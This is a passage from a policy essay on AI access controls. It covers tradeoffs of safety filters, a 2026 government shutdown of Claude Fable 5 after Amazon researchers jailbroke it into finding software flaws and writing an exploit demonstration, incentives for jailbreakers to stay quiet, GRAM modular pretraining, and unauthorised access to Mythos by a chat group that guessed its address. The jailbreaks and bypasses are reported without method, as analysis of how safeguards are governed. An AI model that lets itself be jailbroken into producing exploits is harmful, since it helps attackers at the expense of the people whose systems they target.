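Suppose Fable is worth 100 points to a user and Opus 80. Someone who gets Opus for 5% of requests averages 99 points, compared with 80 if Anthropic had held Fable back. A virologist whose requests all go to Opus gets 80 points either way. On these numbers, releasing Fable with the filter makes most people better off and nobody worse off, which is a strong argument for releasing it. Even Suiche, whose secure code set off the filter, thinks it is better to start strict and loosen the rules later than to let attackers through by accident.

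The virologist may still object to falling 20 points behind colleagues in other fields, and the argument doesn't justify keeping a filter broad once a more precise one is possible. Anthropic's record is mixed. It relaxed the biology classifier within two months of launch and reduced false alarms in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, but more capable models can also bring new restrictions, as the wider margin on Fable 5.1 did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

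The defence also depends on the fallback staying as useful as it was. Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards than Opus 5 because it is more capable, and it refused a laboratory question that Opus 5 had answered. As long as Anthropic offers both, a biologist can easily go back to the older model. If Anthropic retired Opus 5 and kept the stricter filter on Opus 5.5, the biologist would lose help that was once available to anyone.

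## How one reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone

Safety filters block individual requests, but in June 2026 the reaction to a single reported jailbreak cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after the models were released. This is the clearest case so far of a jailbreak reducing access instead of expanding it.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

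Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. The model identified software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

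Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how it then reached the cabinet. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials. It's unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, because Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

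Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

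The order was about hacking, but the public mostly lost the use of Fable for other work. Fable already passed hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Only the vetted defenders using Mythos 5 lost a large amount of hacking ability.

### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also told reporters they believed the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, anyone who learned the technique could have used something close to Mythos 5.

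Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved. One accused it of "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would never have been an order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything.

The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

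Few outsiders defended the order itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models following U.S. government export ban* reports that some thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by calling Mythos too dangerous to release broadly and then selling a version of it to the public. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the conversation on AI safety should expect a tough response if it seems reluctant to address a safety concern. Both are reasons to be annoyed with Anthropic, but neither shows that the jailbreak was dangerous.

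A better defence of the shutdown is that officials were uncertain about the risk. On June 12, they knew that somebody had got past the safeguards of a three-day-old model, and they may not have known how much further the technique could go. They could reverse a shutdown but not a successful cyberattack. This is a reasonable argument for switching a model off for a day or two while testers investigate. It weakens with each further day, and Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days.

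### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main reply was that less capable models could already do what the jailbreak had unlocked. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on such models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

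If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this capability from Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies, which could have got the same output from a Chinese model. The jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, with its best public product at stake. It covers only the results in Amazon's report. A weak model can reproduce an easy result, but that doesn't show what the same technique could have got from Fable on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin. It reports that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the original and the updated safeguards extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the government had considered inadequate.

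Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work that every AI model needs to be able to do. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him calling the order "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the aim was to beat China.

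Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Stamos worked from an analysis of it, so neither assessment was fully independent. But both had more technical information than most commentators, and they agreed with each other. Within two days, more than 80 security executives and experts also signed the open letter against the restrictions, though most of them had probably not seen the report.

Lawyers had separate doubts about the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Harvard Law Review points out that one of the two rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, yet he applied the order to foreigners from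 every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the Fable order amounted to the mandatory approval that the June 2 executive order had ruled out.

### Who got access back first

The talks soon stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts believe no developer can build.

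On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, all US companies and federal agencies. The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, but it didn't cover Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

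| Group | Model | Access returned | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From June 26 | About 14 days |
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | From July 1 | About 19 days |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | Anthropic was still arranging it on June 30 | At least 18 days |

For the last few days of June, the selected American organisations had one of the world's strongest hacking models while the public didn't even have the restricted version, so the gap between them was wider than before the order. Foreign defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted were among the last to get Mythos 5 back, although most of them faced no accusations.

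Foreign customers may also have learned from the order not to depend on American models. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), the former Trump adviser Dean Ball says the government showed it was willing to cut off all foreign use of America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly".

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says Fable may still provide information in a small fraction of the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, until Fable 5.1 reduced these false alarms.

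Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that, in Anthropic's own comparison, found the same flaws. The new classifier may therefore have only moved some of this work to a model that could do it anyway.

More broadly, the company promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, notify the government about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Lutnick's letter records an agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to collaborate on future releases.

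Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that neither side explained what changed the government's mind. A classifier that stops one technique 99% of the time falls far short of the unbreakable safeguards officials had reportedly demanded. Either they came to accept that jailbreaks are unavoidable, or the promises of cooperation mattered more to them than the classifier did.

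### Why the next jailbreaker might keep quiet

The same week as Amazon's jailbreak, shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator announced that they had also "liberated" the model, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor. Anthropic and the reporters who reconstructed the events trace the shutdown to Amazon, though 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* attributes it to Pliny's announcement.

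0DIN, which sells tools for testing AI models, had found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the shutdown cut its tests short. It had found 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. By those counts, the government removed the model that was hardest to jailbreak and left the easier ones online. That could still make sense if a breach of the more capable model would do much more harm, which is the reason one official gave Axios for the focus on Mythos-class models.

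In July, Pliny said they were withholding a universal jailbreak, partly for fear of "more model bans". Nobody else seems to have confirmed that it worked or publicly reported what became of it. Pliny might have been exaggerating, but it makes sense for someone who wants people to have more access to AI to keep a jailbreak private if publishing it could get the model taken offline for everyone.

If someone who finds a jailbreak keeps it secret, a less scrupulous person may find the same weakness and use it for longer. A private jailbreak also gives its owner an advantage over everyone else, so a government that reacts harshly to published jailbreaks may leave fewer people with unrestricted access without making that access any safer.

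The shutdown led to a better way of reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on timing with the company, and can warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks remains much more secretive. However, researchers aren't paid for their reports, and the new channel doesn't protect them if the government overreacts.

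### How developers handled other jailbreaks

More serious jailbreaks than Amazon's have had much milder consequences. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so OpenAI's fix had less outside confirmation than Anthropic's later did.

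AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's findings by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release. The government initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, but the restriction was temporary and applied to a new model, so nobody lost a product they were already using.

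At the other extreme, a developer may not react at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The severity of the jailbreak therefore doesn't explain why Fable was taken offline. The model's abilities explain part of it, since Mythos 5 was stronger than anything else on the market. But GPT-5.5 had roughly matched the earlier Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, so the difference in ability doesn't seem large enough to explain such different treatment. Politics probably also mattered: Amazon's chief executive took the finding directly to a cabinet member, and the administration was already fighting with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude. An independent researcher who found the same weakness probably wouldn't have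 set off the same response.

A quiet fix can also reduce access, though less visibly. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Each loss of access is small but, unlike the Fable shutdown, has no fixed end.

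### When the reaction removes more access than the jailbreak gave

Suppose a jailbreak gives 1,000 people an extra 60 points of capability each, and switching the model off moves a million ordinary users to a weaker one that gives them 20 points less. The shutdown then takes 20 million points from ordinary users to remove 60,000 from the people using the jailbreak, or about 333 times as much. The developer needs the same number of days to fix the jailbreak whether or not the model stays online, so the length of the shutdown doesn't change this ratio.

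| Invented case | Points the jailbreak gives | Points the response removes | Lost for each one gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jailbreakers, full shutdown | 60,000 | 20 million | 333 |
| 100,000 jailbreakers, full shutdown | 6 million | 20 million | 3.3 |
| 1,000 jailbreakers, block on one kind of work that affects 50,000 users | 60,000 | 1 million | 17 |
| Jailbreak adds nothing to other tools, full shutdown | 0 | 20 million | Nothing gained |

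A shutdown might still be worthwhile in the first row, but only if it prevented more than 333 times as much harm per point as an ordinary user's point does good. That is conceivable if some of the 1,000 people could bring down a power grid. In the second row, a much smaller ratio would be enough because the jailbreak has spread so widely. The third row suggests that a developer should first consider blocking only the affected kind of work, if it can do so quickly and reliably.

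Anthropic's evidence puts the Fable case in or near the last row. If eight weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration, the jailbreak had provided almost no access, and the shutdown it prompted removed a great deal. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened the model's full cyber abilities, which would put the case in the first row. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account, though the government may have had information that it didn't share.

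One case can't show how often this will happen. The June order was the first of its kind, its legal basis was doubtful, and it followed months of hostility between the government and one company. Anthropic has since released two more versions of Fable to the public. Government testers now see new models earlier, so officials who worry about a jailbreak may be more likely to delay a release than to order a recall. A delay is less disruptive, but it also attracts less protest, because people are less likely to miss a model they have never used.

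## Whether vetting lets in the right people

Vetting is supposed to make blunt measures like the June shutdown unnecessary. A developer that knows its users can keep a capability available to those it trusts and withhold it from everyone else. Whether that is fairer than a filter depends on how often the checks admit the wrong people or turn away the right ones, and on who runs them.

### Giving defenders the advantage

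The cybersecurity programmes resemble a strategy called differential access, which means shaping who gets strong cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its supporters think developers focus too much on how someone could misuse a capability and too little on which defenders could safely use it.

| Approach | Risk of the capability | Who gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
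| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible | Early access and financial incentives for start-ups that protect critical infrastructure |
| Manage access | Medium | Defenders who pass checks, with limits on what each can do | Many independent researchers may write working attacks in order to secure open-source software |
| Deny by default | Highest | A select few | The model's operator keeps it private and uses it to test other organisations' defences |

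The developer chooses an approach based on its own goals, what the model can do and what the potential users are like. The two relevant qualities of users are maturity, which is how well an organisation can use the capability securely, and criticality, which is how much other people depend on the organisation. More capable models normally require more mature users.

A large bank scores highly on both criticality and security maturity. A hospital is just as critical but may have no security team. A small business scores poorly on both, so under managed access to a high-risk model it might get no more access than the general public. The maturity rule is hardest on the hospital, which must already be fairly secure before it can get the tools that would make it more secure.

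The strategy's main solution is to reach such organisations indirectly. Developers can prioritise software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others, or release simpler tools with reduced capabilities. In the "deny by default" example, a hospital would learn its weak points without using the model. Approving one security firm with 200 hospital clients may well do more good than approving ten hospitals. But this approach helps only people whom somebody else has decided to protect, and it doesn't help a freelancer who wants to do security work.

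### Locking a capability inside the model

Safety training and filters leave a dangerous ability in the public version of a model, where users can reach it with a jailbreak. Two proposed designs would build the access check into the model's structure.

Wybitul, who proposed matching answers to users' credentials, also sketched a way for part of the model to detect when a check is necessary:

1. The developer chooses a sensitive field, such as advanced virology, and collects examples of it before training.
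2. It adds a small expert module to the model and trains that module only on those examples.
3. A gate learns to switch the module on whenever an answer needs its knowledge.
4. When a user asks how antibodies recognise a virus, the model starts to answer and the gate opens.
5. A mechanism outside the model notices the open gate and checks the user's credentials. If they are insufficient, it stops the answer.

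A separate classifier is often less capable than the model it monitors, so it can miss a disguised request that the model can interpret. In this design, the model's use of the module reveals the topic. For borderline cases, Wybitul suggests letting the answer continue and logging it for later review, so honest users would face fewer refusals. The design is still theoretical, and the rest of the model might learn enough virology from ordinary text to answer without using the module.

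Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built and tested a related design called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. GRAM runs the model without the sensitive module for users who lack permission, rather than stopping an answer halfway.

Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive field. The core learns from ordinary text. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from such papers, but in the main experiment the core learned from them only half the time, so specialist knowledge collected mostly in the module. During some of the training on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module was switched on, which taught the core to work with or without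 it.

The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The more obvious method, data filtering, leaves the sensitive texts out of the training data and needs a separate run for every version.

Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio to measure how much ability remained. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A ratio of 1 means no ability is missing.

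| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, with four removable topics | 26 million | 0.95 on topics kept, against 0.96 for data filtering |
| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language | 800 million | About the same as data filtering, for a fifth of the training cost |
| The same fields, with only half the training data labelled | 800 million | 0.60 on removed fields, against 0.85 for data filtering |
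| Seven sizes of model, with only virology kept | 50 million to 5 billion | Larger models lost more of the removed abilities and kept nearly all the others |

The half-labelled experiment may matter most in practice, because nobody can label every dangerous passage in a frontier model's training data. Data filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, much of that knowledge still seems to end up in the virology module.

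### Whether a missing ability resists jailbreaks

A jailbreak should achieve much less if the model lacks the ability it is meant to unlock. Roland and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, but they tested a more invasive attack, retraining models on about half a million tokens from a field the models were supposed to lack. Retraining restored most of the ability in models that had been fully trained and then made to forget the field with a standard method. Models with the GRAM module removed resisted retraining about as well as models that had never seen the field's texts.

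Larger models were also more resistant. Part of that trend may come from the test, because the attacker's sample stayed the same size while the models' training data grew. The two largest model sizes also had only one run each.

A ratio of 0.6 is still far from zero. A strong general model can also work with information it never learned, so someone could give it a virology textbook and ask it to reason from that. The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as the biggest Llama 3.1. Models that small would probably have done this badly, but a frontier model might do it well. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also measured how well models predict text rather than whether they can complete tasks.

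Removing a module also works poorly if a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. Finding a software flaw takes much the same understanding of code as fixing it, so removal may work better for virology skills than for hacking skills.

A missing module could be better or worse for honest users than a filter. A pupil asking about natural selection should get a normal answer, because school biology stays in the core. A virologist without permission might get a poor answer instead of a refusal and not realise that a module is missing.

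Even a perfect version of GRAM would only check whether an account has permission, so anyone who got hold of a vetted account could use the ability withheld from other users. Attackers have more reason to target vetted accounts as such designs get better at stopping jailbreaks.

### People who get in by mistake

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its best-known restricted-access programme, a small group that met in a private Discord chat started using Claude Mythos Preview without authorization through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address.

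Bloomberg found that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

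Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that CISA, the civilian agency whose job is to defend America's networks against cyberattacks, didn't have the model. Anthropic's restrictions had left the agency out but failed to stop a chat group from getting access.

The group apparently didn't need a jailbreak, and a passport check wouldn't have stopped an insider who already had a legitimate role. The risk of such a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each has a probability p of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n people is

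1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each vetted person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18% for 200 people and more than 99% for 5,000. A developer with a large programme therefore has to assume that some access will leak, and it needs to notice quickly when that happens.

Anthropic's current rules are meant to make accounts harder to steal or lend. Organisations must replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From December 15, even the lowest tier will require login methods that resist phishing. An organisation that exceeds the seat limit in a higher tier loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. These rules do little about a trusted employee who turns dishonest. Usage records could help catch that person, but organisations exempt from data retention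 can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping records.

OpenAI says in its application form that its extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards. There seem to be no public figures on how many vetted accounts have been stolen, lent or misused.

### People who are wrongly kept out

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it approves or refuses, so the evidence of wrongful exclusion comes from complaints and from the rules. In July, Anthropic wrote that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but it did not estimate how often.

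On OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check for Trusted Access for Cyber but then being told the account was unverified or ineligible. According to the thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a colleague on the same team got in after a few attempts, and Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the scheme didn't support retries or appeals.

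Another user lost access in July because their paid subscription had lapsed. The user reports in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that they subscribed again but received neither an approval nor a clear refusal. Five more researchers told TechCrunch in August that OpenAI had revoked their access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error.

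These accounts are too few and one-sided to show that wrongful refusals are common, and OpenAI has reorganised the scheme since some of them. But they do show how much a refused applicant depends on someone being able to look into the case. An error in vetting can shut someone out of a whole field of work for months, whereas a user blocked by a filter can rephrase the request.

Other people are excluded because the rules leave no room for them. A small penetration-testing firm that lacks an industry accreditation or a comparable credential needs all of the following to join Anthropic's middle tier:

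- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with professional certificates
- a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past year

A highly skilled tester who works alone fails the third requirement, and a firm founded six months ago fails the first. Each requirement is reasonable by itself. The first, for example, helps exclude criminals who register a fake company just before applying. But together, the requirements favour established firms.

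Individuals must show photo identification, which excludes people who don't have any and people like the dissidents mentioned earlier, who may have good reasons not to tell a company who they are.

Hospitals can apply for the lowest tier, but those with old systems and few staff may struggle to meet its technical requirements. The alternative is to hire a security firm. Anthropic lets approved firms use the models on behalf of clients, but each service needs a separate approval, and the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

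A published approval rate would show little about whether vetting lets in the right people. A programme that approves 90% of applicants could be refusing mostly criminals or mostly freelancers. The rate also leaves out people who don't apply because they have no passport or can't meet the requirements.

### The power to decide who is trusted

Whoever controls the list of trusted users can help friends and hurt rivals. In August, OpenAI told Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that it would end the contract that lets Cursor offer OpenAI's models. It proposed a cutoff date of November 12. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, citing earlier breaches by Musk's companies. Cursor has about one million paying users, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026).

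That dispute concerned ordinary access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for distrust. But it had a conflict of interest, because it was judging whether to trust a competitor. The same conflict would arise if a rival or persistent critic applied to a vetted programme. There don't seem to be any documented cases of a developer refusing an applicant for being a rival or critic, but such cases would be hard to detect if the developer gave no explanation.

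Government approval replaces the company's conflict of interest with a political one. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework, the thresholds for including a model or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still secret in September.

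Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that models under review must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that several officials take part in the review instead of a single office.

None of this explains how a company becomes a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" but reports that the criteria are unclear to people outside the administration. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

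Security is a reason to keep parts of the process secret, because an attacker who knew exactly which tests a model must pass, or how the government checks its partners, could prepare for them. But security doesn't explain why an honest hospital supplier can't find out whether it is eligible.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in June that the executive order's vagueness could let the government punish companies that have "any sort of conflict with the administration" (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). Anthropic's experience that month makes the worry easy to understand. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought the order was at least better than the informal approach before it.

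The Associated Press reported that OpenAI objected to government approval as a lasting default when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. The objection is fair when applied to secret, case-by-case approval. It would be more persuasive as a general argument against gatekeepers if OpenAI's own scheme gave refused applicants a reason and a second chance.

Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, argue for public authority over access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They propose stricter access conditions for more capable models. Anyone could use models for learning, models for research would require registration and identity checks in proportion to the models' capabilities, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models.

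Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide which tier a model belongs in. Developers can decide themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Legislators can set thresholds, which carry more authority but are imprecise and slow to change. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would publish the criteria, the evidence required and the conditions of access. This body would not sell products or compete with applicants.

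That is a good argument for an independent institute, but not for the current White House process. Having a public body decide is fairer than leaving the decision to companies when people can read the rules and challenge the decisions. Otherwise, an applicant may be better off with a company that at least publishes its requirements, and can apply to another company if rejected. Toh and Jain's top tier would also exclude individuals, so moving the decision to a public body wouldn't by itself help freelancers.

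### What other countries can get

Foreign applicants depend on both the American developer and the American government. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how quickly the government can overrule the developer. Washington's June export order cut off all foreign access less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos to fifteen partner countries.

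Allies get some special treatment, but it may not include access. Axios reported that in April OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on what its new cyber model could do. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the White House framework.

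The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, held its summit in France in June, days after the cutoff. The talks covered giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). On the day the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation. China also offers developing countries cheap or free models.

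Winter-Levy and co-authors think a country's best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives such as open-weight ones. They expect the harshest restrictions if progress is fast and the gap is large. In this scenario, called Chokepoint World, a few companies have models that nobody else can copy, and American security agencies push to limit who gets them. Allies might secure access for their government agencies, but the public would get much less, and the world would divide into AI haves and have-nots.

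Their advice for that scenario is to control something the United States needs, such as part of the supply chain for AI chips. A country that makes essential chip equipment can bargain for access, but most poorer countries have nothing comparable to offer and would have to rely on whatever models others publish. At present, that would leave them roughly three to seven months behind the frontier and mostly dependent on Chinese developers. They would fall further behind if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

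Countries without access to a restricted model can still benefit when others use it. If an American partner finds a flaw in a widely used browser, the repair protects users in Kenya too. But software used only by Kenyan banks or hospitals doesn't benefit unless a vetted organisation chooses to examine it.

### Conditions for fairer vetting

**Published criteria** let people see whether they qualify and prepare the evidence they need. Anthropic already publishes detailed requirements for each tier, so a vetted programme can run without keeping its criteria secret. A developer or government can publish what applicants must prove without revealing how it detects forgeries. The criteria should also give people without an employer another way to qualify, such as a record of flaws they have found and responsibly reported.

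**Appeals** would help the people in the forum threads. Anthropic allows refused applicants to apply again after seven days, which is more useful if they have new evidence than if the reviewer made a mistake. In a proper appeal, the developer gives a reason for the refusal and a different person reviews the case. The reason can be brief if details would help a criminal. Appeals needn't take much staff time. If 10,000 people apply, the developer refuses 1,000 and half of those appeal, reviewing the appeals at one hour each would take 500 hours, or about three months of one employee's work.

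An outside auditor could measure both kinds of error, wrongful refusals and wrongful admissions, without publishing anyone's name. The auditor could recheck a random sample of refusals. If 30 out of 200 turned out to be eligible, an estimated 15% of refusals would be wrong. Test applications with false credentials would show how easily impostors get in. Reporting the results separately for individuals, small firms and foreign applicants would show whether the errors fall mainly on one group. For a government list, the auditor would also have to be independent of the officials who choose the partners.

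**Time limits** should apply to decisions on applications and to the access granted. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days but sets no target for the highest. Approved users should have to renew their access, so that a former employee doesn't keep it indefinitely. Exclusive access for partners should end on a fixed date unless the developer or government can justify an extension. Google's partners had Gemini 4 Carbon to themselves for 13 days. A longer head start may be necessary when dangerous flaws take months to fix, but once an open-weight model can do the same work, withholding the capability from honest users protects very little.
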